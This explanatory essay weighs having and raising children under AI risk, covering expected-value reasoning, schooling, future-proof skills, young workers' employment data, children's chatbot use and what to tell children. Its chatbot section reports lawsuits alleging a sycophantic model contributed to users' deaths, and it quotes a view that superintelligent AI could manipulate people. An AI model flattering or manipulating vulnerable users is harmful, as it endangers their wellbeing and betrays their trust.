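The terms from q³ onwards add up to q³/(1 − q), so the total is positive when q² is greater than 2/3. The parent therefore needs a better than two-in-three chance that the world will outlast the hard years, which means a yearly chance of catastrophe below about 18 per cent.

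Few people put the risk as high as 18 per cent a year, which implies about an 87 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years. If the hard period lasts three years instead of two, the limit falls to about 13 per cent a year, which is still very high.

One respondent gave up on having a second child as their timelines shortened from a 30 per cent chance by 2040 to more than 70 per cent, and then shortened further. A 70 per cent chance by 2040, spread evenly over the years from 2022, is only 6 or 7 per cent a year. Even if all of those futures were catastrophic, the total in the example would be comfortably positive. The effect on work may have mattered more to the decision. According to an answer in the same thread, much depends on whether a child would get in the way of reducing AI risk, and its writer thought that one would.

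The same reasoning can favour having children sooner. A parent who starts now has more time to reach the good years, and will have more attention to spare if AI later changes life very quickly.

The example also assumes that the first years are bad, and one mother found that they weren't. Before her first child was born, she thought having one would not be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she had "a sudden and very deep feeling" that it would have been worth it even if the world ended tomorrow. A parent like her has no loss to recover, so there is no limit to calculate. She acknowledged that her experience doesn't settle what other parents should expect, and a contributor to *Why do EAs have children?* compared the first three months to torture for whoever gets up at night to feed the baby. But her experience suggests that people can be badly wrong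 in advance about whether a short time with a child would be worth it.

The sum leaves out the distress of expecting one's child to die. A commenter without children thought this was an obvious flaw in the idea that having a baby is a bet you can't lose, because parents describe a protectiveness stronger than anything else they have felt. If that distress took half a point from every year in the example, the limit would fall from 18 to about 9 per cent. Some worried parents feel it less constantly. One parent told the person who expected to be in mourning from the first day that there was plenty else about their own daughter to pay attention to.

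### What people decided

In 2023, Mowshowitz advised having children, almost without qualification. He wrote that children make the world and their parents' lives better "even if the world then ends", and that they give parents something to protect. He was not much worried about lost work, since there is a limit to how much creative work anyone can do in a day. He would reconsider only for people working directly on AI risk or uniquely placed to help. He had "a very small number of names" in mind and did not count the reader among them.

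The point about creative work is reasonable for a parent who sleeps through the night, but a new baby interferes with the productive hours as well as the spare ones. *Should you have children?* identifies a different gap. If a few people should put saving the world first, then a bad enough future and a large enough chance of improving it would change the answer for anybody. Mowshowitz doesn't say where that threshold is. His exception is probably too narrow for Habryka, who was worried about a whole community's ambitions.

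People who shared many of the same fears made different choices. The commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was having a child anyway, and offered this as proof of sincerity. A parent of four said they would not have decided against children because of AI. Another commenter would have loved to have children but had ruled it out for fear that they would die early, and said career was not a factor. A 34-year-old with an older partner said they had become less likely to have biological children and more likely to adopt, though the couple's ages were already part of the reason. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters?*, an EA Forum post, describes having children as "probably good despite AI risk", but as something its author wants to think through first.

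These accounts can't show how common each choice is, because people who answer such questions on a forum are unusually interested in them. A reader of Salamon's post wondered whether people working on AI alignment were postponing or giving up on children because they expected disaster. Nobody in these discussions cites a survey that answers this question, for AI researchers or anyone else.

National birth rates would be a poor substitute. They were falling well before many people worried about AI, and the economist Robin Hanson lists eight social trends that plausibly contribute, including longer career paths, denser cities and higher expectations of parents. Fear of AI is not on his list, and if it had a small effect, that would be very hard to separate from the effects of the other trends.

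## How should children be raised if careers may disappear?

Parents who already have children have to plan for the possibility that careers will disappear. Wise uses a comparison with blacksmiths in 1750 to warn against both ignoring the change and acting on it decades too early.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise follows a rule for avoiding both mistakes, though she doesn't state it. She prefers things that are good for her children whether or not the world changes, and she takes only small risks when betting on change. For example, if she takes them on an extra trip and the future turns out to be normal, they will have lost little by missing a week of school and will still have had the trip. Taking them out of school for good would do much more harm if she turned out to be the "crackpot" she is afraid of being.

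Mowshowitz gave a general reason for small bets in his 2023 advice. He thinks there are few good ways to give up a lot in a normal future for a better time in a strange one. A little extra fun or borrowing may help, but the benefit soon runs out, and even the most extreme forecasts he had seen left enough years for people to face the consequences. He also repeated a story that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned for nuclear war, didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect to live that long, though a commenter looked for a source and couldn't find one.

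How far parents should favor enjoying the present over preparing for the future depends on how much they already think about the long term. One LessWrong commenter thought the advice to shift towards the present was probably good for analytic people who think about the long term a lot and bad for people who don't, but added that the second group wasn't reading the essay.

### Forecasts in late 2026

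Nearly three years after the essay, forecasters still disagree about AI timelines. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

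Two weeks later Patel published a conversation between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo saw an over 50 per cent chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil saw a chance of around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

A child who is 12 now will be about 14 at the start of 2029 and about 26 in 2040. If Kokotajlo is right, the competition for college places may be pointless before this child enters it. If Erdil's median is right, the child could finish a degree and work for several years first. Patel's change of mind also makes planning harder, since a parent who had planned a child's upbringing around Patel's spring forecast would have had to revise the plan by autumn.

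### School

In June 2025 Wise published a follow-up about school. She finds it "pretty absurd" that schools are in effect preparing her children for 2019. In her dream world the children would have a good tutor, plenty of time outdoors and visits to real places. But she keeps them in the local public school, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the lessons.

Wise's main reason for sending her children to school is that other children are there. Homeschooling families are probably right that a classroom wastes much of each child's time. But her older children usually want to spend their spare time with other children, and most of the neighbours' children are in school, or in a programme or camp when school is out. Joining homeschooling groups would mean a lot of driving. During the pandemic, one of her children had to draw things she loved and drew her classmates as little heads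 on a screen.

The parents' lives matter too. Wise and her husband both value their work, and she expects a good private tutor would cost much more than any nanny they have had. One of her children also dislikes doing learning activities with her much more than doing similar work from school. Wise observes that people who discuss children's autonomy pay little attention to who will leave a job to support it. She quotes an acquaintance's complaint about people who want to marry a physics PhD and then "keep her at home".

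These reasons apply under almost any forecast. Even if the curriculum turns out to be useless by 2035, the children will still have had their friends and the parents will still have had their jobs. The reasons depend much more on the school. Wise says that her children's school is a good fit, that she would look harder at alternatives if it weren't, and that she has no experience as a parent beyond elementary school. If a child were lonely or bullied at school, Wise's main reason for sending children there would favor taking that child out.

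The follow-up is also more convincing than her 2024 argument that her children would be no happier out of school, which she based partly on her family's experience of the pandemic. The pandemic kept children away from their friends as well as their classrooms, so it is a poor guide to homeschooling in an ordinary year.

Wallace's magazine article also covers bolder approaches. Alpha School, a chain of private schools, teaches academic subjects through software for about two hours a day and leaves the rest for workshops and projects. Aaron Stupple, a doctor and father, argues for raising children without rules, even about food, bedtimes and screens. There isn't strong evidence that either approach prepares children for a world without careers. Alpha's high scores are hard to interpret because families who choose a fee-paying school differ from those who don't, and Stupple's own household is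 a very small sample. Alpha also mainly promises to teach the ordinary curriculum faster, which would fix the inefficiency Wise complains of but wouldn't help much if the curriculum is out of date.

### Skills

Wise expects that in futures that go reasonably well, AI will do most jobs better than people. She guesses that the remaining careers might be ones where people want a human for aesthetic reasons, such as live music, or where robots can't manage the physical work, such as childcare, nursing or plumbing. But she doesn't try to train her children for any of these.

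She asks instead what would give them a good life if everyone received a basic income from the state and nobody needed to work. She expects a lot of people to play a lot of video games, and she would like her children to have other options. Her list includes:

- planning and carrying out projects;
- writing outside school, and creative work such as music, art and game design;
- friendship, handling conflict and understanding other people's views;
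- dealing with one's own emotions;
- telling reliable information from unreliable information;
- sport, cooking, building things, gardening and exploring.

Readers of the 2024 essay mostly offered advice for getting or keeping an advantage. How useful each suggestion is depends on which future children face.

| Advice | Pays off if | Does little if |
|---|---|---|
| Wise's list | people have free time, with or without jobs | the child needs a qualification to earn a living |
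| Repairing and building | robots stay clumsy, or supply chains fail | robots become cheap and dexterous |
| Skill with AI tools | people work alongside AI for many years | the tools need no skill, or do the whole job |
| Inherited money and status | labour loses its value but owners keep their property | the state provides for everyone, or ownership stops counting |
| A calm, clear mind | people survive | nobody survives |
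| First aid and stored food | power, payments or deliveries fail for a while | nothing fails, or the disaster is total |

The parent who recommended repair skills thought these would keep their value longest because they combine brains with dexterity. Someone who replied to a similar suggestion said that this judgement may not hold in ten years if AI changes everything, and that 30 years ago people probably assumed the opposite about which jobs were safe. Robots may also be able to do physical work soon. Patel reports that Erdil, in the conversation with Kokotajlo, expected AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Mending a boiler is much harder, but robots could improve in the ten years before a child of eight starts looking for work as a plumber.

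The same parent wanted to leave the children money and social status, expecting that people would no longer be able to improve their position through effort and that society would return towards aristocracy. Mowshowitz also thinks that starting with capital would be very important in some changed worlds. This is the most serious alternative to Wise's approach, because it addresses a future her list leaves out, in which AI does the work and its owners keep the proceeds. Gardening and friendship would still be worth having in that future, but they wouldn't pay the rent. But the advice is of little use to parents with nothing to leave, and it conflicts with being more of a grasshopper, since a family can't pass on money it has spent on travel.

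Several parents recommended that children become "AI-native", meaning comfortable using AI from an early age. A parent of four sons supported a looser version of this. The parent spent a lot of time at a computer from about 1988 and now has a job that nobody could have recommended then, because it didn't exist. This is a better argument for letting children explore than for teaching them a particular tool. Software from 1988 is no use at work today, and the chatbots of 2024 will probably be just as outdated by the time a child who was eight that year applies for a job.

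In 2023, Mowshowitz suggested learning to code. He argued that coding would help people keep up with events, and that if AI wiped out the demand for it, they would have bigger problems. But that loss of demand might be a serious worry for a 22-year-old with a new computing degree.

Teaching children to be calm looks like the safest choice in the table. The commenter who proposed it reasoned that people can always learn skills on the job, especially if they have a clear head. The evidence was an unusually calm six-month-old whose parents believed he had picked it up from them. He may have been born that way, and a baby's calm can't show whether calm helps people learn skills at work.

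Stored food and first aid led to the longest argument. One commenter worried that a cyberattack or a government shutdown of the internet could stop electronic payments and empty the shops. The person who replied agreed that such disasters might become more likely, but pointed out that a child's day still has only 24 hours and that digital skills might become more valuable too. Storing tinned food takes little of that time and is useful in a storm, so it easily passes Wise's test, while years of training in farming and carpentry would pass only if the child enjoys them.

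Her own list does well by this standard because most of its items are worth doing at the time. Some may also be useful at work. Another commenter passed on an account of children at an informal basketball game who spent more time arguing about the rules than playing. A nearby adult thought they needed a referee, but the account's author thought that learning to argue and compromise would matter more in their lives than learning to shoot.

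Wise's friend made the related point that children shouldn't build their self-image too much around a career. One reader would therefore stop asking children what they want to be when they grow up. This would do no harm even in a normal future, where many people change careers anyway.

### What has happened to young workers

In some occupations, a degree has already become a less reliable route to a first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll data to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the highly exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employers seem to have hired fewer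 beginners rather than dismissed more of them.

From November 2022 to June 2026, young people's employment fell about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. The 19 per cent is the gap between the two groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), not the share of jobs lost. About half of it reflects growth in the less exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked.

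Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found less to worry about. Unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

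Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a job as a junior analyst and takes one in a less exposed occupation adds to the gap in the payroll data but not to unemployment. For parents, this looks more like 1750 than like the end of careers, since most young people who want work still find it, though fewer find it in the more exposed occupations.

Another of the payroll results is that young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach from textbooks, while experienced workers' employment rose in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Those experienced workers already had years of practice, which no parent can give a child in advance, so the result favours apprenticeships over lectures less than it seems to. If employers hire fewer beginners, practical experience becomes both more valuable and harder to get.

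### Contact with chatbots

Wise is more cautious about AI itself than about school. She guesses that the risk of her children "falling into some weird headspace", or falling in love with an AI, outweighs the benefit of early practice. She quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who expects that AIs will be "cool, cutting, sophisticated, intimidating" if they want to be, and that sufficiently superintelligent ones will know people better than they know themselves. She writes that in a few years she may be unable to keep her children away from this "coolest of cool kids", but that she isn't trying to hasten that.

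It has quickly become harder. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12, including more than a third of nine-year-olds, have used a chatbot or an AI companion (a program that acts as a friend or partner). These figures come from a survey of 1,211 young people in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

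Most children say they use chatbots not only for homework but also when they are stressed, lonely or anxious, according to Chatterjee's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). This is closer to what Wise fears than asking for help with maths, though still far from falling in love with a chatbot. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) mentions a study of students that linked some uses of AI with mental health concerns but did not establish the cause. Unhappy children may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

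The worst reported cases have gone to court. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of teenagers and adults. The claims include wrongful death and assisted suicide, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), and the plaintiffs say OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or too eager to please. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted many more cases from state attorneys general and noted a US Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 a group of states was investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users.

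Lawsuits give one side's account of the most extreme cases, and millions of children have tried chatbots, so the risk to any one child may be very low. But the alleged harm is so severe that a parent could reasonably decide that modest help with schoolwork isn't worth even a small risk.

Some parents think the help is more than modest. One commenter's eight-year-old used ChatGPT when he struggled with maths or English, including versions set up as a maths tutor. It could explain an idea in different ways, set exercises and encourage him, and he loved it. But another parent kept their children away from ChatGPT and image generators, seeing no good in letting a child who is proud of drawing produce a picture in seconds.

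These two parents disagree less than they seem to, because the first uses AI to help a child do something difficult, while the second objects to AI that does it for the child. Wise's worry applies most to private friendships with companion apps, which neither use much resembles. Her policy of waiting also fits the way she plans elsewhere, because a child who starts using chatbots at 12 instead of 8 can probably catch up within weeks. Waiting until the child leaves home would be less sensible, because the child would then start using chatbots without a parent nearby.

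### What to tell children

Wise's "not a lot" is close to Mowshowitz's advice. He wouldn't hide the danger of AI from his children, just as he wouldn't hide the danger of nuclear war. But he thinks it unhelpful to tell children that they may not get to grow up, and expects a formal talk, like the ones parents give about drugs, would upset them without doing any good.

A commenter asked him how and when he would present the information, and knew of no concrete policies for doing so. Someone without children replied that the problem isn't new, since every child learns about death and many have faced the prospect of war. One parent thought young children mind dying themselves and being separated from people they love, so the death of everyone else would add less to their distress than to an adult's. The parent thought they might even find some comfort in the idea of everybody dying together.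 In this parent's experience, learning about death led to some tears at bedtime and few other obvious effects.

The same parent described an eight-year-old who asked whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. The father said definitely not, because humans wouldn't be extinct as long as the child was alive. The child said this didn't make it any better.

Frightening news can also stay with a child. An early reader of the blog version of *Raising children on the eve of AI* learned at nine or ten that the sun would one day swallow the Earth, and still remembered it decades later. He seems to have come to terms with it, but that event is billions of years away, and a teenager who expects disaster within ten years has less time to do the same.

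The LessWrong moderator's question about honesty and wellbeing has a fairly good answer for small children. Parents can answer the child's questions truthfully and briefly, without volunteering more. This works less well as children get older, because they pick up more outside the family, as Wise's did with climate change. With so many children now using chatbots, they are likely to hear about AI from classmates or ask a chatbot about it, and a parent who has said very little won't know what they have been told.

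Older children will also ask about work. A parent who urges a 16-year-old to study for a career, while privately expecting careers to vanish, is hiding something that affects the child's decisions. Because Wise is uncertain, she can truthfully tell a teenager that nobody knows how long ordinary careers will last, and that she might be wrong about the whole thing. A parent who is nearly sure of disaster can't honestly say that, and neither Wise nor Mowshowitz explains what such a parent should say instead.
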